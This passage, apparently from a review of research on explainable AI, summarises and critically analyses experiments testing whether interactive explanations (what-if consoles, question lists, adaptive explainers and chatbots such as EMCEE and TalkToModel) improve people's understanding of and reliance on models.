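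Cheng and colleagues tested whether education changed the effect of interaction and found no significant difference. Participants with a bachelor's degree scored 1.11 questions higher on the quiz, but their estimated gain from interaction was 0.90 questions smaller than other participants'. The standard error of that estimate was 0.68, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain about two questions smaller to one slightly larger. The two experiments therefore don't really conflict over education, because neither provides good evidence that it matters or was large enough to show that it doesn't.

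The two experiments point in different directions on interaction itself, and their tests may be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues asked what the model would do if an input changed, which is what users of the interactive explanation had been trying out. Zhou and colleagues also asked for definitions of the parameters, the right equation for a given situation, and the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. A few sentences of text may prepare people for those questions at least as well as an animation does. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments also differed in the algorithm, the content of the explanations and perhaps access to the tool during the test.

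### Later experiments

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey of empirical studies, reports mixed evidence on whether interaction improves understanding. The later experiments most similar to these two changed the subject or the content of the explanation, so none is an exact replication.

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) studied laypeople's understanding of an automated car-insurance price. Some of the 80 participants could rearrange a feature-attribution explanation and see how the price would vary with other values of a feature. These options made people more satisfied, but Bove and colleagues report no matching gain in objective understanding. With 80 people split evenly, an experiment can reliably detect an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, so this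 one would probably have found an effect as large as Cheng and colleagues' but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Ratings can look much more favourable. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) evaluated an interactive tool built on a causal model. Participants rated it 6.11 on average for model understanding, compared with 4.34 for SHAP. But the two explanations contained different information, so the difference can't be credited to interaction alone. The ratings also measure perceived rather than actual understanding.

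In a follow-up on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, Yeh, Cowit and Howley (2023) gave every participant an interactive explanation of the algorithm and varied only the part about its limitations. One group worked through interactive modules, another read a short summary with images or animations, and a third received nothing about the limitations. Average scores on questions about the limitations were 94%, 92% and 88%. The third group did significantly worse than the other two, but the summary group did not do significantly worse than the module group. With 64 participants and scores this close to the maximum, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference between those two. The summary group also trusted the algorithm less and rated the explanation lower than either of the other groups.

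*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which taught general ideas about AI, such as bias in training data. The researchers analysed data from 605 people, who either used an interactive tutorial, read the same material as a PDF or received no tutorial. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about AI incidents, including a recruiting tool that ranked women lower.

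When Zhao and colleagues compared the groups directly, adjusting for earlier scores, PDF readers scored only 1 percentage point lower than interactive users. The standard error was 3 points, so an advantage for interaction of more than about 7 points is unlikely. People without a tutorial scored only 4 points lower than interactive users, and neither difference was significant. The researchers still conclude that interactive tutorials are effective, largely because scores in the interactive group rose significantly on several topics. But a significant rise in one group and a smaller rise in another don't establish that the groups differ.

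The results also varied by topic. On fairness, interactive users improved from 61% to 78% at choosing solutions, while PDF readers went from 61% to 65%. On how datasets reflect their creators' assumptions, PDF readers improved more at identifying the problem, from 37% to 70%, compared with 46% to 65% for interactive users. Among interactive users, the amount of interaction was weakly or not significantly related to how much their scores improved.

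## Changing the inputs while deciding with AI advice

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants scored higher on a quiz about a model when they could change its inputs, but they never had to decide whether to follow its advice. Liu, Lai and Tan let people change the inputs while making decisions with a model's advice. Their experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, is the largest direct test of whether this helps.

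### Three prediction tasks and a what-if console

Two of the tasks concerned recidivism. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant awaiting trial would break the terms of release by being rearrested or missing a court date. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Each record listed seven attributes, including age, race and criminal history. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and guessed whether the person was a physician, surgeon, psychologist, teacher or professor.

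Liu, Lai and Tan trained a linear model for each task and deliberately left some kinds of case out of the training data. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the biography model from texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases similar to the training data and ten from the excluded range. The researchers expected people to catch more of the AI's mistakes on the excluded cases, where the patterns it had learned might not hold. They argue that most earlier experiments used only cases similar to the training data, on which the AI performs best.

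The table gives the percentage of correct predictions by the AI and by people working without it. Guessing would score 50% in the recidivism tasks.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, most people would have done better by simply following the AI. On unfamiliar recidivism cases, the AI was about as accurate as people, so participants could gain only by telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

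Participants trained on five or six example cases, then made 20 predictions. With static help, they saw the AI's prediction and coloured highlights showing which attributes or words counted for or against it. Interactive help added a what-if console. In the recidivism tasks, participants could use sliders, buttons and menus to change any of the defendant's attributes and see whether the prediction changed. With biographies, they could delete words and choose how many to highlight. The console also listed the model's weights.

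The experiment had six conditions:

| Help in training | Help while predicting |
|---|---|
| None (two examples only) | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Each condition had 216 participants from Mechanical Turk, for a total of 1,296 per task. Participants who received help while predicting saw the AI's prediction along with the case and decided only once, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

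### Accuracy and agreement with wrong predictions

Interactive help did not make people significantly more accurate than static help in any of the tasks, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the recidivism tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six conditions, so even people with no help did about as well as the rest. In the biography task, people who had either kind of help while predicting were generally more accurate than those who didn't. On familiar cases, every group in every task did worse than the AI alone.

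These null results are stronger evidence than most because the groups were large. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 216 people per group are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. One person's accuracy on ten cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a benefit of four points or more on either kind of case. It could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

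In Liu, Lai and Tan's experiment, the interactive group also had more information, because the static display hid the model's numerical weights. The extra information would normally favour that group, which makes the absence of a benefit more striking. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) criticise many comparisons of static and interactive explanations for this difference in information. They gave 64 people equivalent information and found that control over the explanations did not improve objective understanding.

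The researchers had also hoped that the console would help people reject wrong predictions. They measured overtrust, the share of the AI's wrong predictions that matched the participant's answer. Overtrust did not differ significantly between people who had interactive help throughout and people who had static help throughout. In the pretrial task, those with interactive help throughout had the highest overtrust of the six groups on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, although the difference from static help could be due to chance.

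On familiar pretrial cases, people who had the console throughout agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than with correct ones, so their discrimination was below zero. The console may not be the cause, because other groups in the recidivism tasks showed the same tendency. A likely reason is that people and the model judge defendants by similar facts. When a defendant with a long record complies with the terms of release, both will tend to get the case wrong, so the person agrees with a wrong prediction.

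### Perceived usefulness and time

In both recidivism tasks, people with interactive help throughout were more likely than people with static help throughout to say that the help they received while predicting was useful. No form of help significantly improved accuracy in these tasks. In the biography task, where help did improve accuracy, the difference in ratings was not significant. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that predicting recidivism is unfamiliar to most people and that the console may have made it feel easier.

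In the reoffending task, people who trained with the console and then had static help were more likely to find that help useful than people who had static help throughout. Both groups saw the same kind of display while predicting, so the display can't explain the difference.

Participants in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 minutes in the others. Part of the gap comes from the group without any help, which trained on only two examples. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted people to explore the console fully. The interactive groups therefore spent more time and had more information, but did no better.

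### How people used the console

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot with 15 people recruited through university mailing lists, who thought aloud while working on the pretrial and biography tasks. Each participant had the console for one task and static explanations for the other. Some used the console only when prompted, while others played with it so much that their sessions ran long. One participant tried it on the first few examples to see when the prediction changed, then felt no further need for it. Another understood the controls but said, "I don't know what I should do", and asked for examples of how to use them.

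Liu, Lai and Tan responded by adding a video demonstration and an on-screen reminder to use the console. They did not require people to use it, so the average results, which include people who ignored it, may understate any benefit to those who used it well.

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), people who could edit a bird photograph to see how the AI's prediction changed often felt overwhelmed by the number of possible edits. Some made several edits at once and couldn't tell which one had changed the prediction. The paper suggests allowing only one edit at a time.

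The pilot also revealed a problem that better instructions would not solve. In the pretrial model, a drug charge raised the predicted risk that a defendant would break the terms of release, while a violent charge lowered it. Participants thought this was the wrong way round and tended to reject predictions based on it. The researchers suggest that defendants facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose, but participants had difficulty thinking of such reasons. The console could show them how the charge affected the prediction, but not whether that effect made sense.

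### Demographic features and prior beliefs

After the recidivism tasks, participants named the three attributes that had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used the console at any stage named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than people who had seen only static explanations. In the reoffending task, console users named race and sex more often, and the severity of the charge less often. Liu, Lai and Tan conclude that interactive explanations might reinforce human biases.

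They describe this finding as preliminary. They also note that race, age and prior crimes were the three attributes most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so participants who named race may have been partly justified as far as prediction goes.

Users may also have named race because they saw that the model relied on it, since the console had a control for race and listed the model's weights. They would then have learned the pattern from the model, which is a different problem from having their own views confirmed. The researchers did not ask participants what they believed beforehand, so the answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

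Still, what-if tools could plausibly strengthen existing beliefs. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a "positive test strategy", in which people check the cases they expect to confirm a hypothesis and neglect the ones most likely to disprove it. A user who suspects that young defendants are a bad risk might lower the age on the console, see the prediction change to a violation, and stop there. This would show only that the model's prediction matches the user's suspicion. It would show even less in the pretrial task, because the model had no data on defendants under 25 and was extrapolating from older people.

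*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) raises the same concern about an experiment in which people learned an abstract task with counterfactual explanations as feedback. Some of the weaker performers may have formed a wrong idea early on and then looked only for evidence that supported it, but the experiment did not test this. To test it, researchers would have to record people's beliefs before and after they use the tool and log which changes they try.

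### Objections to the experiment

Liu, Lai and Tan accept that judges might perform differently from crowdworkers, but they defend using crowdworkers on the grounds that they did better than chance and that judges find the task hard too. They also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Crowdworkers in that experiment were only about 58% accurate on their own, but with AI help they outperformed the AI. This shows that crowdworkers can benefit from AI help on a hard task, but not that judges would use a console in the same way, since a judge has experience to compare the model's behaviour with.

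Recidivism may also be too hard to predict for any explanation to help. Seven attributes are little help in predicting what a person will do over the next two years, and a console can't supply the missing facts. The researchers included the biographies partly for this reason, because most people have some idea how a surgeon's biography differs from a teacher's. On that task people had plenty of room to improve and static help did raise their accuracy, so the console's failure to raise it further is harder to dismiss. However, the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on familiar biographies, so the best strategy was usually to follow it.

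The models were also simpler than many in use. Liu, Lai and Tan chose linear models because these are easier to explain, and expect people to have even more trouble with complex ones. They may be right, but users also have less to learn from a console when the model is linear, because a list of its weights already describes it completely. With a complex model, trying out changes might be the only way for users to discover how the attributes combine.

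### Editing an image classifier's attention

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested a more complex model with more technically skilled users. The model identifies a bird by comparing small patches of the photograph with patches of similar training images. The 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, saw the model's answer and decided whether to accept it. In the static version, they saw five training images with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches the model should use and get a new prediction. In one example, the model misidentified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak.

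Participants made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20, and about half of the model's answers were wrong.

| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Correct answers accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 45.3 | 46.2 |

The two versions gave almost the same results, but the experiment was small. If the 70 batches are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a change in accuracy between a loss of about 5 percentage points and a gain of about 6. The true range is probably wider, because some people completed several batches.

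Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often participants accepted the model's original answer after changing the patches. If the model kept that answer, participants accepted it 91% of the time when it was correct and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If the model changed its answer, they accepted a correct original answer 75% of the time. They accepted a wrong one 38% of the time if the new answer was also wrong, and 35% if the new answer was correct. Participants seem to have treated a stable answer as more likely to be right. Stability is a reasonable clue, but it misleads people when the model is consistently wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because the photographs on which the model kept its answer may also have been easier or harder for people to judge.

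The researchers suggest that editing could not help much on this task because the birds were large and well centred, so the model was usually already using the right part of the picture.

### Training with editable explanations

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, tested whether editable explanations seen only in training would affect later decisions. They randomly assigned 360 people to see either fixed or editable SHAP explanations while learning to classify five mushrooms as edible or poisonous. People with the editable version could change a mushroom's features and see how the scores and the predicted probability changed. All participants then classified 20 new mushrooms without explanations or predictions, either deciding for themselves or handing the decision to the AI, which was right on 16 of the 20. They won 15 points for each correct decision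 and lost 10 or 25 for each wrong one, depending on their group.

The two forms of explanation did not differ significantly in how satisfied people were, how much they said they trusted the AI, or how often they handed decisions to it. People kept 65% of the decisions for themselves and got 45% of those wrong, while the AI got about 20% of its decisions wrong. At those error rates, someone facing the 25-point penalty would lose about 3 points on average by deciding alone and gain about 7 by delegating.

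Participants' main error was therefore relying on the AI too little, and practice with editable explanations did not significantly reduce this under-reliance. Participants chose whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment measured their general willingness to use the AI, not their ability to recognize specific bad advice.

### Explained investment advice

Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, studied advice about people's own savings, whereas participants in the experiments described so far judged defendants, biographies, birds and mushrooms. French law requires sellers of life insurance, a common investment in France, to explain why a plan suits the customer. Bertrand and colleagues tested whether such explanations help customers of a robo-advisor, an online service that recommends investments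 automatically.

Robex is a simplified robo-advisor built for a research project. In *Towards Informed Decision-making*, an earlier presentation of the project, Bertrand describes Robex as a set of rules based on discussions with French financial supervisors. Customers answer questions about matters such as their goals, age and aversion to risk. Robex gives each answer a risk score and uses the scores to choose a plan.

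In the experiment in *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), 256 participants entered their own details and received either a suitable or an unsuitable recommendation. Each saw no explanation, a static graphic, a graphic they could modify, or a conversational explanation, making eight groups of 32. All the explanations linked the participant's answers to the recommended plan. Participants then said whether the plan seemed right for them, answered test questions about the plan and the explanation, and rated their trust in Robex.

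Explanations did not improve appropriate reliance or understanding compared with no explanation. Participants understood unsuitable recommendations less well than suitable ones but did not necessarily reject them. An explanation that accurately links a customer's answers to a plan may not help much if the customer doesn't know what a suitable plan looks like.

However, the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. Each participant judged only one recommendation, so discrimination can be measured only by comparing acceptance between the groups given suitable and unsuitable recommendations. With 32 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in discrimination between two formats only if it was at least about 50 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence that the modifiable graphic was no better than the static one.

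Bertrand and colleagues report that conversational explanations increased users' trust in the recommendations, sometimes to their detriment. They suggest that people may find a conversational format familiar or treat the system as more human. The conversational version also relied more on text than the graphical ones, so the wording, as well as the dialogue, may have contributed to the effect.

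## Choosing questions from a list

One participant in Liu, Lai and Tan's pilot understood the what-if console but didn't know what to do with it. A list of ready-made questions removes that difficulty, because users only have to pick one. Letting people type their own questions may not remove it. In a pilot for a planning tool, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026) found that laypeople often struggled to put a question into words. They used the explanations less than intended and asked a narrow range of questions, so the researchers added a feature that suggests questions.

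The clearest evidence that choosing questions can help people understand a model comes from the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues.

### Learning a model that predicts income

The model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and investment gains. The interactive group clicked on questions next to a chat window, where the answers appeared as a conversation. The static group read a report with all the answers in the same order. Nobody could type a question, so the software never misunderstood one.

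The list offered seven questions, in this order:

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most for this prediction? | LIME |
| Which attributes matter least? | LIME |
| How strong is the influence of each attribute? | Chart of LIME scores |
| What would have to differ for the prediction to change? | Counterfactuals |
| How much could differ without changing the prediction? | Anchor |
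| What happens if one attribute changes and the rest stay the same? | The model's output for each other value of that attribute |
| How are the values of an attribute distributed in the data? | Summary statistics |

The experiment had three phases. Participants first predicted the incomes of ten people without help, which measured their intuition. In each of the ten rounds of the learning phase, they predicted one person's income, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then made a prediction for a slightly altered version of the same person, with the changes highlighted. In the final test, they saw the ten people from the first phase again and predicted the model's output for each, without explanations.

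Because some cases are harder than others, Mindlin and colleagues scored the first and final tests with item response theory. Their version assumes that a participant with ability θ answers a case of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A participant whose ability equals the difficulty of the case has a 50% chance of being right, and one whose ability is a point above the difficulty has a 73% chance. If everyone answers the same cases, this formula ranks people in the same order as a count of correct answers. The researchers compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks, so adjusting for difficulty probably made little difference.

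That test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often each group scores higher. With 53 interactive and 54 static participants, there were 2,862 pairs. The published statistic, U = 998, means the interactive participant scored higher in about 65% of these pairs, counting ties as half. This corresponds to an advantage of roughly 0.55 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 55% to 75%, so the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to large.

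Mindlin and colleagues report p = 0.004 for this difference and p = 0.39 for the difference in intuition before the explanations. Both figures match a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided values would be about 0.007 and 0.78. The main result is still significant, and the groups started out almost equal.

The groups did not differ significantly in their scores during the learning phase, their self-rated understanding of the model, or their confidence in their final predictions. With about 53 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than half a standard deviation.

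The advantage may have appeared only in the final test because, during learning, participants were tested on someone very similar to the person in the explanation they had just seen, so they didn't have to remember much. In an earlier version of the paper, Mindlin and colleagues report that participants given the static explanation often made the same predictions in the final test as at the start. They may have followed the report while they had it and gone back to their intuitions afterwards.

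### How far the result can be trusted

The study's main weakness is that it excluded 93 of its 200 recruits, some of them for justifying a final answer by "Work Life Balance", an attribute with random values. The static report always listed this attribute as the least important, but users of the question list learned this only if they asked a question that revealed it. Excluding people for this reason could therefore have removed question-list users who understood the model poorly because they had explored too little, which would make the list look more effective than it was.

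The paper gives only the total number of exclusions, so the size of this bias is unknown. If the 200 recruits were split evenly and the excluded people would have scored about the same in both groups, the advantage across all 200 would be about 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.55.

If the advantage is real, its cause is still unclear. Interactive users chose which answers to read and saw them one at a time, while static users got everything at once. Dividing the explanation into smaller portions might have helped just as much, without any choice or dialogue. An experimenter could test this by showing each static participant only the answers that one interactive user had opened, in the same order. The interactive group may also have spent longer on the explanations. Mindlin and colleagues report a median time of 26 minutes for the whole study but no separate times for the two groups.

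The researchers also chose material that made the task easier. In a preliminary study, 80 computer science students worked with an all-numeric diabetes dataset. Some looked up medical terms online or guessed, and they struggled to remember numerical thresholds from one patient to the next. The main experiment used income data instead, in which most attributes are familiar categories. The researchers also created the learning cases by changing one to three attributes of the people in the final test. The result shows that participants remembered how the model treated people like those they had studied, but it does not show that they could predict its output for very different people.

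Finally, participants never had to decide whether to follow the model's advice, and neither the explanations nor the analysis distinguished between its correct and incorrect predictions. The experiment therefore did not test whether better understanding leads people to rely on the model more appropriately.

### Which questions the best learners asked

Among the interactive users, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 with the highest final scores to the 15 with the lowest. The high scorers asked more questions overall, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. They typically started with the most important attributes and then looked at changes to single attributes. Low scorers more often went straight to the single-attribute changes, and they stopped sooner.

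Starting with the question about the most important attributes makes sense, because there are many attributes to ask about and knowing which ones matter helps people avoid wasting questions on the others. But that question was also at the top of the list. People who started with it may simply have been working through the list carefully, and careful people would probably score higher with any explanation.

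In the interactive group, the use of questions about individual attributes correlated with final understanding at 0.51, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But the earlier version of the paper, which describes the same 107 participants, reports no significant correlation between the questions people asked and their understanding, so this finding is uncertain. Even if the correlation is real, it can't show that asking these questions caused the higher scores.

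Both high and low scorers rated the single-attribute answers as the least useful. If those answers did help people learn, a designer who relied on user ratings would remove the most valuable question from the list. In Liu, Lai and Tan's recidivism tasks, by contrast, people rated the what-if console as useful although it did not make them more accurate.

Mindlin and colleagues did not assign different question orders at random, so their study cannot show what effect the order had. The loan experiment by He and colleagues has a similar problem. They acknowledge that the fixed order of messages in its scripted chat may have influenced which explanations people opened.

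*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments on the order of cases, rather than of questions. A total of 713 participants accepted or corrected the explanations of a fictional image classifier, and the order in which they saw the cases had only a small effect within a session. This is mildly reassuring about experiments that show everyone the same sequence of cases, but it is little help in deciding whether a general question should come before a specific one.

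### Explanations that adapt to the listener

With a question list, the user has to work out what to ask next. An adaptive explainer estimates what the user has understood and chooses what to explain, so the user has less to work out. Mindlin and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on such systems as mixed. They cite Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp (2023), *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations*, as evidence that interaction can improve objective understanding but may take more time and leave users less satisfied. They also cite work by Axelsson and Skantze in which adaptive explanations were not consistently better than non-adaptive ones.

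A follow-up from Bielefeld University, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), tested an adaptive explainer that taught 199 people the board game Quarto! in short text messages. One group received each piece of information once and could not respond. The other two groups could click a smiley to show whether they had understood, or type a comment or question. For one of these groups, the system tracked only which facts each person seemed to know. For the other, it also estimated each person's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to take part, and used these estimates to decide whether to repeat, rephrase or add something.

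Participants then answered 32 questions about the rules and about situations in the game. The fully adaptive group scored significantly higher than the fixed group on general understanding, by roughly 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.028). The group whose knowledge alone was tracked scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher than the fixed group, but this difference was not significant. The two adaptive groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra estimates helped, although the researchers conclude that the broader model of the user is beneficial.

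The adaptive groups also received more explanation, averaging about 147 messages compared with 80 in the fixed version. Each message stayed on the screen for five to eight seconds, so the fixed explanation took about 7 to 11 minutes and the adaptive ones about 12 to 20, excluding pauses for typing. Repeating every fact in the fixed version might have produced a similar gain. The researchers regard the longer explanations as a sign of successful adaptation, which is reasonable for a teaching tool, but the difference in length makes it unclear how much of the gain came from adaptation and how much from repetition.

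As in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood. Users of the adaptive versions felt more in control but found the explanation less consistent. Sometimes the system recognized a question correctly but explained something else first, because it had estimated that the user lacked the background for the answer. It did not tell the user why, which a human teacher would normally do.

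### Asking why a hotel was recommended

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or services, has tested question lists on personal choices with no objectively correct answer. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, asked 170 people to choose a hotel from 30 recommendations. Everyone could click to see why the system had recommended a hotel, and saw the share of positive and negative guest comments on features such as price and location. Half the participants could then ask about more features, ask what guests had reported about a particular feature, and read the comments.

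A later experiment with 162 people compared clickable questions with a chatbot that accepted typed questions, and again gave half of each group more options. Hernandez Bocanegra (2022) included the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, and published it with Ziegler as *Explaining Recommendations through Conversations* (2023). The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

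| Rating | First experiment: fewer options | First experiment: more options | Later experiment: fewer options | Later experiment: more options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 3.92 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| Transparency of the system | 4.02 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| Help with choosing well | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.98 |
| Trust | 3.86 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 3.91 |

People with more options gave higher ratings throughout. The differences were significant except for transparency in the first experiment and help with choosing in the later one.

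These ratings don't measure whether people chose better hotels or whether their extra trust was justified. The more interactive versions also contained more information, because only their users could read the guests' comments. Of the individual aspects of the explanations that people rated in the first experiment, only sufficiency still differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. That is what one would expect if the extra content mattered more than the interaction.

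In the first experiment, only 48% of the people who had the extra options used any of them. About half of those who saw the opinions in a table or bar chart asked what guests had reported, but only one of the 27 who saw them as text did.

Typing questions instead of clicking on them made no significant difference to any rating in the later experiment. The average ratings for the two interfaces differed by less than 0.1 points, and a chatbot advantage of more than about 0.15 points in explanation quality is unlikely, given the data. The interfaces also differed in other ways. The chatbot's users received nine example questions beforehand, and its answers summarized opinions on at most two features, while the clickable version showed up to ten in a table. People who were used to reading charts and tables rated the clickable version's explanations more highly.

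To train the chatbot, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler had collected 1,806 typed questions about hotel recommendations. Most people wanted to know about the hotels. Only 24 questions concerned the system, its algorithm or the data it used, and none was a "what if" question. The researchers suggest that people might ask more about a system that had rejected their loan application. Still, the best learners in Mindlin and colleagues' study most often asked about the effect of changing an attribute. People who have to write their own questions may never think to ask about this.

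## Free conversation with experts and chat systems

In a free conversation, people can ask anything, and a knowledgeable partner can notice what they have misunderstood. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether such conversations help, before anyone built a chatbot to hold them. It used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which human experts typed answers into a chat window while participants believed they were talking to a computer.

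### Talking with a hidden expert

The 120 participants were students and staff at a university in Singapore. They saw explanations of image classifiers, which are models that name the object in a photograph. Some participants saw LIME explanations, which outline the parts of the photograph that most supported the model's answer. Others saw Grad-CAM explanations, which lay a heatmap over the photograph, with the most influential regions in red.

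To test understanding, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to choose the best of three models, whose accuracy on new images was 84%, 72% and 57%. Participants did this for five photographs, and guessing would score 33% on average. All three models gave the same answer for each photograph, so only their explanations differed. In one example, the best model relied on a cat's head and body, while a weaker one also used the background.

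Participants took this test and answered 13 rating questions. Half of them then discussed one explained photograph with an expert. The other half studied the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Everyone then repeated the test and the ratings. The table shows average scores before and after.

| Explanation and group | Correct choices (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanation method (1–7) |
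|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38 → 53 | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37 → 40 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82 → 92 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81 → 79 | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation improved the score by 12 percentage points more than reading did, with either type of explanation. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points. People who had discussed LIME still chose the wrong model almost half the time.

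Both groups spent about 15 minutes on the explanation, so extra time can't account for the difference, but extra information could. The readers had one page about the classifier, the explanation method and the example, while the experts could define terms and add facts that weren't on the page. A third group that read transcripts of other people's conversations would have helped separate the effect of the information from the effect of being able to ask questions. Boredom may also have affected the readers, who had to wait for a timer to run out. Those who read about LIME rated explanations as less useful afterwards than before.

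The conversations suggest why a static explanation might fail. Participants asked 397 questions, and only 16 were about how to read the picture. Most were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Several people took the heatmap literally and thought the model identified animals by their body heat, and one asked whether it needed a heat sensor. Others thought that LIME was the classifier. Zhang and colleagues often could not anticipate such questions, but researchers could now correct the most common misunderstandings with a sentence or two of static text.

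The choice among models is an easy test of whether people can interpret an explanation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked photographs for which the better models had more sensible explanations, so participants could succeed by following a simple rule: prefer the model whose explanation highlighted the animal and not the background. People who saw Grad-CAM explanations chose correctly about 80% of the time before any conversation, although they rated their understanding near the middle of the scale. Many of them had probably already found the rule. It would mislead them if an accurate model had an odd-looking explanation or a poor model had a convincing one.

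Participants also never had to judge whether a particular prediction was right, so the experiment did not measure how well they would make decisions with a model's advice. They rated their trust in the explanation method, and the researchers did not test whether the increase in trust was justified.

### Replacing the expert with a language model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with a chatbot instead of the expert. They built the chatbot, EMCEE, by training LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles text and images, in five rounds. In each round, the model generated 2,000 practice conversations about explanations, a separate program removed answers it classified as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. The filter was 79.5% accurate on test sentences.

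Twenty people talked with EMCEE, 20 talked with the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 read the explanation for 15 minutes. Each participant saw one of four explanation methods, so each combination of group and method had only five people. The table averages the results across the methods.

| Group | Correct choices (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanation method (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
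| Reading | 45 → 47 | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46 → 54 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| EMCEE | 46 → 67 | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The improvement in correct choices differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.007). Calculations from the published test give EMCEE a 19-percentage-point advantage over reading, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 31. LLaVA-1.5's advantage over reading was 6 points, which could easily be chance, even though its users felt they understood the explanations much better than before. The evidence that the extra training helped is weaker, because EMCEE's 13-point advantage over LLaVA-1.5 would not remain significant after correcting for the three comparisons between groups.

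EMCEE seems to have done about as well as the human experts. It raised scores by 16 points for LIME and 12 for Grad-CAM, compared with 15 and 10 for the experts in the earlier experiment. But each of EMCEE's figures comes from five people, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

Unlike the experts, EMCEE often gave wrong answers. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and rated 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA-1.5's as factually correct. Even so, EMCEE users' trust in the explanation method rose by almost a full point. Someone who has to ask what SHAP is can't easily recognize a false answer about it. Current language models are much stronger than LLaVA-1.5 and probably make fewer such errors.

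### How TalkToModel turns a question into a query

One way to prevent invented answers is to let a language model interpret the question but not write the reply. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system of this kind. Suppose a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

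1. A language model translates the question into commands from a fixed list. In this case, the commands select the patients over 30, get their predictions, add 10 to their BMI and get the predictions again. The software blocks any output that would not be a valid command.
2. The system runs the commands on the diabetes model and the patient data.
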